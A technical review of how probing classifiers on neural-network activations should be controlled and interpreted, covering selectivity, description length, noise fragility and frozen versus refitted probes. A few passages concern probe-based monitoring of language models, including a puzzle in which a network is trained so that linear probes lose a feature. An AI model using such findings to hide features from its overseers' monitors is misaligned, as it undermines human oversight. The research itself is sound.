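Accuracy on parts of speech falls by 0.6 points from layer 1 to layer 2, while control accuracy falls by 6.0. Word identity is a strong clue to the part of speech, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe does slightly worse on layer 2 because word identity is harder to read there. If they are right, the drop does not indicate a weaker representation of parts of speech. Their experiment doesn't show whether they are right, since it doesn't remove word identity from either layer.

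Using fewer training examples and using a well-chosen penalty each made probes with hidden layers more selective when predicting parts of speech. Early stopping is not always a problem, since stopping after as few as 1,500 steps instead of 100,000 had little effect on that task.

Control accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model, which would not happen if it measured only the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task differs from real language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

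Random-label controls can be adapted to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success or failure from activations at different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could do well by recognising the position and predicting its average success rate. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position and trains new probes on them, using the penalty chosen for the real probes. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models. If the penalties differed, this gap could come from the fitting.

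### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard the labels are to learn as well as how accurate the probe becomes. It measures this difficulty by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes 1 bit. At 0.9, it takes about 0.15 bits.

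Their online code first sends 0.1 per cent of the labels without a probe. It then trains a probe on these labels, uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, and retrains on everything sent so far, repeating until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent. A feature that a probe learns from few examples gets a short code, so description length is closely related to the area under a learning curve.

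They tested this on the same part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code, real task | Code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Layers 1 and 2 differed by only 0.2 points in accuracy, and their order reversed with a different random seed. But the code for layer 2 was 20 per cent longer than for layer 1, and this difference was stable across seeds. Description length can therefore show a decline when accuracy is too close to its ceiling to show one.

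Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. They varied the depth and width of the probe but not the scale of the activations. If shrinking the activations slows down training, it will also lengthen the code, so standardising the activations is just as advisable when measuring description length.

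### Nuisance controls

A control with random labels cannot rule out a shortcut that predicts the real labels. *Excess Separability* (Florian Braun, 2026) addresses this problem in probes used to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. Such a probe compares suspect questions with reference questions that the model should not have seen, and it may succeed only because the two sets differ in topic or length.

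Braun trains a second probe on nuisance features that do not depend on what the model memorised. These include short strings of characters, text length, the share of digits and the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the text. A layer's excess separability is the ordinary probe's accuracy minus the nuisance probe's. Braun also runs checks with random labels, random directions, sets matched for length, and two random halves of the reference set. A sound method should not be able to distinguish the two halves.

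The subtraction has a fitting problem of its own. In simulations with a fixed difference between the sets, the nuisance probe's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 as the number of nuisance features rose from 96 to 1,200, because the extra features made the right direction harder to estimate from the same examples. The weaker nuisance probe made the ordinary probe look better by comparison, and false alarms rose from 3 to 99 per cent of tests.

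Comparing layers with each other avoids this, because the nuisance accuracy is the same at every layer and cancels out. But accuracy can change with depth for unrelated reasons. In a simulated residual stream, the difference between the texts entered at the start, and later layers only added noise. Probe accuracy fell from 0.754 to 0.657 even though the model had memorised nothing and the original signal was still fully present.

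To correct for such trends, Braun splits the reference set into two groups with different surface features and subtracts the accuracy curve of a probe trained to tell them apart. On real language models from the Pythia family, this curve varied by up to 29 points between layers and depended heavily on the random split. Including the uncertainty from the split raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so Braun draws no conclusion from it. A correction that varies with depth can add uncertainty larger than the drop it is meant to explain.

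### Which controls respond to signal amplitude

The table shows how each measure would respond to three changes in a layer, assuming standardised coordinates, a well-chosen penalty and enough training:

| Measure | Signal halved | Background doubled | Whole activation halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Accuracy on random labels | About the same | About the same | Same |
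| Selectivity | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Description length | Grows | Grows | Same |
| Accuracy of nuisance probe | Same | Same | Same |
| Raw distance between class means | Halves | Same | Halves |

Varying the regularisation penalty, standardising the activations and training the probe for longer show whether a drop arose only from the scale of the activations, so they provide indirect evidence about amplitude. Learning curves and description length depend on how well the classes can be separated. Tests with random labels and nuisance features help establish what information the probe uses, but do not measure the size of the signal.

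The first two columns differ only in the distance between the class means, so researchers who standardise their activations to train a fair probe should also keep the raw activations to measure amplitude.

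## Trained networks in which amplitude and accuracy come apart

A well-fitted probe's accuracy depends on the ratio of signal amplitude to background variation. A network could therefore represent two features at very different amplitudes and a probe could still decode both perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) produced such networks by training them to compute several features at once.

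### Easy and hard features in one network

Their simplest network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, whose inputs were strings of zeros and ones. It was trained to compute two statistically independent features, each at its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Knowing just one of these four inputs doesn't help predict the answer, because changing any of them always reverses it. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

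The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They used a linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and calculated

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance)

For a feature that is on in half of the examples, the label's share of the variance is R² = (Δ/2)² / total variance, where Δ is the distance between the class means. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature about 5 per cent. Amplitude grows with the square root of this share, so the easy feature's class means were about 3.2 times as far apart as the hard feature's.

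Yet a linear probe can read both features from this layer without error. Each output applies a cut-off to a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so its weights are a linear probe, and both outputs are perfectly accurate.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how the easy feature developed. A linear classifier could already decode it with at least 98 per cent accuracy from an untrained network, so training could add at most 2 percentage points. The variance it explained kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. The explained variance was divided by the same final variance at every point in training, so this growth was not just the result of a changing total.

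Lampinen and colleagues tested each feature's influence by adding multiples of its difference vector to the activations. They could reverse the network's answer for one feature on every test example without changing its answer for the other, except when interventions on the hard feature were extremely large. Reversing the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change to the activations. The easy feature had the larger amplitude and share of variance, but accuracy was equal for both, and the hard feature had more influence on its output per unit of activation.

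Amplitude does affect accuracy if a researcher compresses the activations before probing them. Researchers often keep only the first few principal components, which are the directions with the most variance. With two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. Training on more easy features moved the hard feature to later components, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four. A probe restricted to the first four components might therefore miss the hard feature just because the network had learned more easy features.

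A probe can also rely on a large feature when more than one feature predicts its labels. The researchers trained new classifiers on the finished representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. A probe meant for a hard feature could likewise rely on an easier one that happens to correlate with its training labels.

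### Complexity and learning order

Easy features are usually learned first, so the difference in variance might come from learning order alone. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature until they had learned it, and only then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Another part of the explanation is that a network can compute a complex feature in several ways. For example, "exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These methods produce different intermediate results, which leave different patterns in the activations. These patterns count as background for the complex feature even though they come from the inputs used to compute it.

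To include them, the researchers measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the four inputs. This eliminated the gap, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first. A large gap remained in networks that learned both features together. Learning order and the variety of possible computations therefore both seem to affect the gap.

Rare features also explained less variance than common ones. The researchers compared features on in 10 per cent of examples with features on in 50 per cent, and attributed the difference to rare features receiving fewer effective training updates. But part of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature with amplitude Δ that is on in a share p of examples contributes p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance, which is 0.09Δ² for the rare feature and 0.25Δ² for the common one. Even with equal amplitudes, the rare feature would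 explain 64 per cent less variance.

The easiest feature does not always explain the most variance in a network's representation. Colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional image classifiers, but shape explained the most in ResNets, even though they had learned colour first. Adding other objects to the images reversed the ranking of shape and colour in the ResNets. In multilayer perceptrons trained with both the Adam optimiser and dropout, which randomly switches off units, the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy one. In transformers, features reported earlier in the output generally explained more variance.

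Lampinen and colleagues studied transformers that classified strings of nested brackets. These models did not learn every feature perfectly, so the variance a feature explained could be compared directly with the model's accuracy on that feature. Across 32 training runs, the two showed no clear correlation. However, accuracy for each feature varied little between runs, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

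These networks were all small and trained on synthetic data. A real language model represents many more features, which may be correlated. However, Thomas Fel and colleagues found broadly compatible patterns in ResNets trained on ordinary photographs, where simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to affect the networks' outputs more.

### Whether the difference is a bias

The 2024 paper calls these differences biases because all the features have the same "computational role", each determining one output. One could object that computing whether a sum is odd differs from copying an input, which would justify representing the two differently.

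In their 2025 reply, Lampinen and colleagues sympathize with this objection. They accept that the differences reflect real differences between the computations and affect, for example, how large a push is needed to change an answer. They are mainly concerned that common methods of analysis lead researchers to biased conclusions, whatever one calls the representations themselves. A researcher who looked only at the largest components of the simple network would conclude that it computes only the easy feature.

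This seems right for probing as well. The network represents the hard feature with a smaller amplitude, but this does not imply that it computes the feature less reliably.

Probe accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because a system could in principle use a feature throughout a computation while a linear probe found no trace of it. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and the paper suggests that pressure to compute efficiently may push neural networks towards simpler formats. The example does not show that language models are likely to compute this way.

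### Large signals that a probe cannot read

The LSTM is the opposite case, with a large signal but chance accuracy. Its ten-number pattern was stronger than the transformer's, but its last-digit probe failed. Fu and colleagues also calculated how much the strength of such a pattern and the separability of the classes can differ.

The study used embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. A Fourier transform splits the sequence of embeddings for the numbers 0 to 999 into repeating patterns. The Fourier power Φ_T is the combined strength of all patterns that repeat every T numbers. For T = 10, these patterns depend only on the last digit.

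Dividing Φ_T by the number of embeddings, N, gives exactly the variance between the class means, summed over all coordinates. When T = 2, the classes are the even and odd numbers, and this sum is (Δ/2)².

How well a linear probe can do depends on J, the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance along any direction. The paper proves that

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)v_max) ≤ J ≤ Φ_T / (N v_min)

where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest within-class variances in any direction. J reaches the upper limit if the class means differ only along the direction with the least background. It reaches the lower limit if the differences are spread evenly over T − 1 directions that all have the most background.

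Suppose the means of the even and odd numbers are 4 units apart, and the background has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. The Fourier power is the same whether the means differ along the first direction or the second, but under the Gaussian assumption a probe is 98 per cent accurate in the first case and only 58 per cent accurate in the second.

The ratio v_max/v_min, called the condition number, was 8,569 in the LSTM. For ten digits, the upper limit on J is therefore about 77,000 (9 × 8,569) times the lower limit. With a range this wide, we can infer very little about accuracy from the Fourier power.

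Comparing the ten-number pattern with the rest of the Fourier spectrum doesn't solve the problem, because the spectrum sums power over all coordinates and so doesn't show whether the background lies in the same directions as the signal. It does show how much background there is, since the power at all other non-zero frequencies gives the total within-class variance.

The researchers found this in practice by training transformers on altered versions of the same text or with restricted context. All versions had nearly identical peaks in their Fourier spectra, but probes for the last digit differed greatly:

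| Training condition | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.9% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 79.5% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 74.8% |
| One number visible at a time | 50.5% |
| Context limited to two tokens | 46.5% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other texts | 35.9% |
| Numbers drawn at random according to their frequency | About 10% |

These accuracies are converted from the paper's chance-corrected scores, and guessing would give 10 per cent. The last model still had the peaks because the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text already follow the same periodic patterns. When the researchers trained it and the original model further, the original learned multi-digit addition faster, so the model with the stronger probe result also had the more useful representations.

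Adding residual connections to the LSTM lowered its condition number from 8,569 to 1,048 and raised last-digit accuracy from chance to about 45 per cent. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because residual connections change many other things in a network. A high condition number is harmless if the signal lies in a direction with little noise.

The estimates of J are less reliable than the probe accuracies, because 1,000 numbers are too few to estimate the covariance of 1,024 coordinates.

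Amplitude and accuracy sometimes change together. During the original transformer's training, Fourier power and probe accuracy both rose, with no sudden jump in either.

### Adding noise until a probe fails

Adding noise of a fixed size can reveal changes in amplitude that do not show up in accuracy. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on each layer's ordinary activations, then added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the test activations. The critical noise is the lowest tested noise level at which accuracy drops below 60 per cent, so a low value means that the probe is fragile.

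The paper interprets critical noise as reflecting both the margin between the classes and the redundancy of the representation. In the simple model of one activation, it is mostly a measure of signal amplitude. The added noise acts like scanner noise in brain imaging, so if it has standard deviation τ and the probe points along the feature direction, accuracy is

Φ(Δ / (2√(σ² + τ²)))

where Φ is again the bell-curve function, not Fourier power. Accuracy reaches 60 per cent when

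τ = √(3.9Δ² − σ²)

For an accurate probe, σ is small compared with Δ, so the critical noise is almost exactly twice the amplitude:

| Δ | σ | d′ | Accuracy without noise | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 97.7% | 3.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 8 | 99.997% | 3.94 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 97.7% | 1.96 |

Halving the background doubles d′ but barely changes the critical noise. If the amplitude is halved too, the critical noise halves while accuracy stays the same as before either change. The critical noise therefore depends on overall scale, which doesn't affect the accuracy of the best refitted probe.

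Reblitz-Richardson applied it to OLMo-2 1B, a language model whose developers published many intermediate versions. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman", using 240 pairs. They covered all 16 layers at 37 points in the first 36,000 training steps:

| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Late layers |
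|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.2% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.6% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44.0 |
| 20,000 | 94.8% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| 36,000 | 95.3% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

Accuracy stayed near 95 per cent while average critical noise fell by about three quarters. Late layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. Taken at face value, these results would mean that the moral distinction became much more fragile during training and was always more robust near the output.

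### Correcting for activation size

The typical size of a coordinate (its root mean square) grew from roughly 0.13 in early layers to 1.0 in late ones, so the same noise was much larger relative to the activations in early layers. To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to a root mean square of 1 at every layer and checkpoint, retrained the probes and repeated the test.

Most of the pattern disappeared. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise rose from 13.8 to 15.0 instead of falling from 18.3 to 4.7. The ratio between late and early layers dropped to about 2, ranging from 1.8 to 3.1. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, critical noise no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers.

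A second set of probes gave a similar result on sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone. After accuracy had levelled off, raw critical noise fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the rescaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9.

The paper's own results show that activation size affects comparisons between checkpoints at the same layer, although the paper says it affects only comparisons between layers. The raw decline compares the same 16 layers at different times, and it vanishes after rescaling. Activations must therefore have become smaller during training, by a factor of roughly four if the averages are a fair guide. The moral signal seems to have shrunk with them. This would also explain why accuracy stayed steady at 95 per cent, which is far enough below the ceiling that a large fall in d′ would have visibly lowered it.

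In a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.3 to 6.2 between steps 353,000 and 1.4 million. Without a rescaled measurement, we can't tell whether the representation changed or only the size of the activations did.

Rescaled critical noise measures signal amplitude relative to the size of the whole activation, which is closer to the label's share of the variance than to discriminability. Rescaling may also have changed how well the probes were fitted, because Reblitz-Richardson trained each one for only 50 passes through the data.

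The remaining twofold difference between late and early layers is also hard to interpret. Two layers can have the same root mean square but spread their variation over different numbers of directions, so equal noise in every direction can affect them differently. Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not claim that late layers are really more robust, and names a whitened control, not run in the study, that would add more noise in directions where the activations vary more.

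If the added noise had τ² times the covariance of the background, a probe's discriminability would fall from d′ to d′/√(1 + τ²). Accuracy would fall to 60 per cent at a τ of 7.8 for an initial d′ of 4, and at 15.8 for an initial d′ of 8. Critical noise would then track discriminability instead of amplitude, even where accuracy without added noise is saturated. The covariance is hard to estimate, however, because the dataset has fewer sentences than a layer has coordinates.

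### A fine-tuning difference that survives rescaling

Reblitz-Richardson also compared three models after fine-tuning, or further training on new data. All three started from the version of OLMo-2 1B at step 1,000. One was trained on fairy tales and fables with moral content, another on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on writing by Charles Darwin, as a non-moral control. The best layer's probe accuracy was almost the same in all three, at 74 per cent for the stories and 75 per cent for the other two.

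The model trained on moral statements had a critical noise of 5.6, compared with 7.4 for the model trained on the stories and 6.9 for the one trained on Darwin. Reblitz-Richardson first assumed that activation size could not explain the difference, because the comparison used the same layers and training settings. A later check showed that the activations of the model trained on statements were about 10 per cent smaller on average, and 15 to 20 per cent smaller in deep layers.

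The check calculated critical noise directly from the probes' scores instead of using the coarse grid of noise levels. The grid had made rescaling appear to reverse the order of the models. With the direct calculation, the model trained on statements had the lowest critical noise both before rescaling (2.90, compared with 4.11 and 4.63) and after it (1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87).

Rescaling reduced the estimated difference between the models trained on stories and those trained on statements from 1.34 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.47) to 0.44 (0.01 to 0.91). Activation size therefore accounted for about two thirds of the original difference, and the confidence interval for the remaining difference only just excludes zero.

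Reblitz-Richardson thinks that memorising repetitive statements made the moral distinction depend on narrow patterns that noise easily disrupts. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The study leaves repeating the experiment with several random seeds to future work, so the confidence interval may not include the variation between training runs. The interval comes so close to zero that even modest variation of this kind could remove the effect.

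## Testing an old probe and a refitted probe after the network changes

Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes at every checkpoint. Someone who uses a probe to monitor a model may prefer to keep the old one after the model is trained further, because a new probe requires fresh activations and often new labels. If the old probe becomes less accurate, the network may represent the feature less clearly, or the probe may no longer match how the network represents it. Comparing the old probe with a refitted one helps to tell these cases apart.

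### How a frozen probe fails

A frozen probe consists of a direction and a threshold. If the researcher standardised the activations before training the probe, the stored means and standard deviations are also part of the probe and must stay fixed.

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for the negative class and 4 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A threshold of 2 gives 97.7 per cent accuracy. Further training then halves every activation, so the means become 0 and 2 and the standard deviations become 0.5. The old threshold now equals the mean of the positive class, so the probe misses half of the positive examples. It still gets almost all the negative ones right, and its accuracy falls to 75 per cent.

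The AUROC stays at 0.998 because halving all the scores does not change their order. Moving the threshold to 1 restores accuracy to 97.7 per cent.

The change of scale lowers accuracy here only because the threshold is not at zero. With class means of −2 and 2 and a threshold of 0, halving the activations would not change any decision. A constant shift can lower accuracy just as much. If the network adds 2 to every score, the old threshold runs through the centre of the negative class, and accuracy is again 75 per cent.

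If the feature direction has turned, a new threshold cannot fully restore the frozen probe's accuracy. If background variation is equal in all directions, turning the feature direction by an angle θ multiplies the frozen probe's d′ by cos θ, because the probe picks up only the part of the signal that lies along its own direction. At 60 degrees, a d′ of 4 falls to 2. With the best threshold, the frozen probe then reaches 84.1 per cent accuracy, while a refitted probe still reaches 97.7 per cent.

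### Five tests in order

A researcher can separate these causes by changing one part of the probe at a time:

1. Run the frozen probe unchanged. If its accuracy holds up, the old direction and threshold still work.
2. Keep the direction but choose a new threshold, using labelled examples that are not in the test set. If this restores accuracy, the scores have only changed in scale or offset.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the frozen probe's scores. If it is as high as before, the old direction still ranks the examples equally well, and any remaining loss of accuracy probably comes from a poorly chosen threshold. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the direction now ranks the classes in reverse.
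4. Train a new linear probe, with as many examples as the old one had and a newly chosen penalty. If this restores accuracy, the feature is as linearly decodable as before, but along a different direction.
5. Train a small nonlinear probe. If only this one succeeds, the activations still contain the information, but not in a form that a linear probe can read.

The table applies these tests to the example. In the last row, half of the positive examples have moved from 4 to −4, so the positive class now lies on both sides of the negative class.

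| Change in the network | Frozen probe | New threshold | AUROC of frozen probe | Best linear probe | Best nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| All activations halved | 75.0% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| All scores raised by 2 | 75.0% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Feature direction turned by 60° | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.921 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
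| Signal halved, background unchanged | 73.9% | 84.1% | 0.921 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Positive class split in two | 73.3% | 73.4% | 0.500 | 73.4% | 96.8% |

The frozen probe's accuracy is nearly the same after each of the five changes. It is identical for a turned direction and a halved signal, but refitting the probe distinguishes them. Full recovery after refitting does not prove that the signal amplitude is unchanged, because a refitted probe also recovers fully when all activations are halved, which halves the amplitude.

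### A feature that only a nonlinear probe can read

A small text classifier from a 2026 puzzle for students of AI safety stores one feature much as in the last row of the table. The network detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food, a colour or a country, with more than 95 per cent accuracy on each. Linear probes on one of its hidden layers reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of these features. For countries, the linear probe's AUROC is 0.487, about chance, while a probe with one hidden layer reaches 0.987.

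The network stores "country" on almost the same axis as "food". The sign of an activation's position on the food axis shows whether the text mentions food, and its distance from zero shows whether the text mentions a country. Texts that mention a country lie closer to zero. The squared position alone predicts "country" with an AUROC of 0.976. The two features are statistically independent in the data, so the probe does not rely on a correlation between them.

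In a variation on the puzzle, a similar network was trained alongside a linear classifier that predicted "country" from two of the network's coordinates, and training rewarded the network for making this classifier fail. During training, the AUROC of a linear probe fell from about 0.78 to 0.52. At the end, a nonlinear probe still reached 0.97, and the network itself still identified country texts with 95 per cent accuracy. A researcher who used only linear probes might have concluded that the network had lost the feature.

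Hewitt and Liang's random-label controls help check whether a nonlinear probe has merely learned the task itself. In the puzzle, the network's own correct answers are better evidence that the information was there.

### Forgetting in continual learning

The difference between frozen and refitted classifiers also matters in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks one after another. After training on a new task, networks often do much worse on the old one, a drop that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

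Researchers usually measure forgetting by the accuracy of the old task's output layer. This layer is a linear classifier that stays fixed while the rest of the network keeps learning, so it works like a frozen probe. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that the old output layer would fail completely if the network only reordered the features that feed into it, even though the network would have lost no information about the old task.

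In one experiment, a ResNet was trained on half the classes of a ten-class image dataset and then on the other half. Accuracy on the first half fell from 85 to about 64 per cent. The accuracy of a linear probe refitted on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent, so refitting recovered roughly three quarters of the loss. On the five earlier blocks, the accuracy of refitted probes changed by at most 1.3 points.

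An earlier study used a similarity measure called CKA to infer extreme forgetting in the upper layers of the same kind of network. CKA is 1 for representations that match up to rotation and overall scale, and in the last block it was only 0.22. Evidently, a representation can change a lot and still keep most of its linear decodability.

Davari and colleagues also trained networks on ten tasks in a row, with ten classes each, so guessing would give 10 per cent. They measured accuracy on the first task:

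| Network | Output layer after task 1 | Same output layer after task 10 | Refitted probe after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Wider ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-101 (deeper) | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

All three networks appeared to forget almost everything when tested with the old output layer, regardless of size. The refitted probes show that the wider network kept the most usable information. Even after refitting, accuracy in the smallest network was about 17 points lower than at the start, which suggests that linear decodability had declined too.

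### Refitted probes in fine-tuned BERT models

Researchers have used BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, to study whether fine-tuning a language model on one task destroys what it had learned about others. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, then trained new linear probes on every layer. One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped.

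After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, the probes for swapped words became less accurate, mostly in the upper layers. Over layers 7 to 12 of RoBERTa, accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points when the probe used only the first token, and 4.9 points when it used the average of all tokens. Fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability raised accuracy by 5.4 points for the first token and 1.7 points for the average.

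Part of the change may therefore be in which tokens carry the information. In support of this, Mosbach and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on acceptability, the first token drew on a wider range of other tokens in the last layers. A researcher who refits a probe at a single token could mistake a shift of information between tokens for a gain or loss of information.

The probes were refitted after fine-tuning, so a change in the direction that encodes the information cannot explain the drop in accuracy. But fine-tuning could have either removed the information or only made it impossible to separate linearly, and these results can't distinguish the two. Nonlinear probes might have helped.

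Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, did use probes with hidden layers, but they asked a different question. They probed for the labels of the tasks they had fine-tuned the models on, so one would expect accuracy to rise. It did in every case except that of a small BERT model fine-tuned to classify the functions of prepositions, where probe accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.1 per cent.

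They also found that during fine-tuning, the groups of activations for different labels moved apart in different directions and by different distances, although their relative positions stayed largely the same. This movement is more complicated than a change of scale and could make a frozen probe fail even while the labels become easier to separate.

### A direction that turns with little loss

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested frozen probes for harmful requests on four language models and their successors. The training data were 450 prompts that used alarming words in both harmless and harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Each model had two successors, a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model and an ordinary chat model.

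Tsatsos compared the direction between the class means in each original model with the same direction in its successors. It had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The frozen probes nevertheless worked almost as well as refitted ones on new types of prompt. The AUROCs for the distilled models were:

| Original model | Direction turned by | Frozen probe, original model | Frozen probe, distilled model | Refitted probe, distilled model |
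|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

For the two larger models, the frozen probe scores no lower after distillation than before, but it scores slightly lower than the refitted probe. Comparing it only with its own earlier score would miss this loss, because the distilled models separate the classes slightly better than the originals do. With so few prompts, some of these differences may be noise.

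If the background were equal in all directions, the frozen probes should have kept a fraction cos θ of the refitted probes' d′, or 82 to 86 per cent, but they kept 88 to 98 per cent. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn lies in directions the probe does not use. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that ordinary angles between probes predict accuracy poorly.

The old threshold caused more problems. Tsatsos tested the frozen probes on a separate set of prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these requests in the original models and 38 to 68 per cent in the distilled ones. But on the same set, the AUROC for telling these requests from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042. The old direction still ranked the prompts about as well as before, but the scores had probably shifted relative to the old threshold.

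Frozen probes do not always transfer this well. Leask and Al Moubayed found cases in which probes transferred poorly from a base model to its fine-tuned version, partly because of simple transformations of the representation. A frozen probe is unlikely to transfer between independently trained models, because their coordinates need not correspond at all. To avoid this problem, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by comparing it with the activations for a fixed set of reference examples, which any model can process.

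Theory also suggests that representations can differ in their coordinates without any loss of information. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) show that if two models always produce the same outputs through linear output layers of the same structure, an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) must connect their final representations. A probe for one model therefore has a counterpart for the other, even if the original probe fails there.

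### A decline that refitting does not repair

Sometimes a refitted probe also gets worse. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, studied this in small image encoders, using synthetic images so that the right answers were known. Each image combined three factors (an energy and two shape coordinates) with random grain. The encoders learned without labels from pairs of images that had the same three factors but different grain, and the training objective rewarded similar outputs for both images in a pair.

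At every checkpoint, Kakati fitted new ridge regressions to predict the three factors from the encoder's activations, and averaged their R² on held-out images. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this average rose and then fell abruptly, ending 0.14 to 0.28 below its peak. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and most of the eleven measures that don't require labels kept improving.

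Since Kakati refitted the regressions each time, a turned direction or an outdated threshold cannot explain the decline. Several further checks make other explanations unlikely:

- Two kinds of nonlinear probe also showed the decline. At the final checkpoint, each did no better than ridge regression in 12 of the 13 runs tested.
- The main probes read an average over all positions in the image, which could have hidden information at particular positions. Regressions on single positions and on all positions together declined too.
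- Retesting the main regressions and the nonlinear probes on 2,000 newly generated images changed the average R² for the shape coordinates by less than 0.02, so the result did not depend on one set of test images.
- A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, did not decline in any of ten runs on the same kind of images.

Kakati counted 56 declines across 147 runs with various settings, and in 55 of them the encoder lost almost exactly the same combination of the three factors. This combination is a direction in the space of the factors, not in activation space. R² for the lost combination fell by at least 0.302 in every decline, while the same calculation gave a fall of at most 0.107 in runs without a decline. In the 13 runs that Kakati examined most closely, two other combinations remained almost perfectly readable. A badly fitted probe would be unlikely to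 fail on the same combination so consistently.

The decline also disappeared in all runs when Kakati changed the training so that the two images in a pair shared their energy but only part of their shape. The test images and probes are unlikely to explain the decline, since Kakati used the same ones for both kinds of training.

Together these checks are strong evidence that linear decodability fell. They do not prove that the information was gone, as Kakati acknowledges, because some untested probe might still recover it. The decline alone also does not show whether the encoder responded less to the lost combination or whether other variation grew.

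### When the text changes instead of the network

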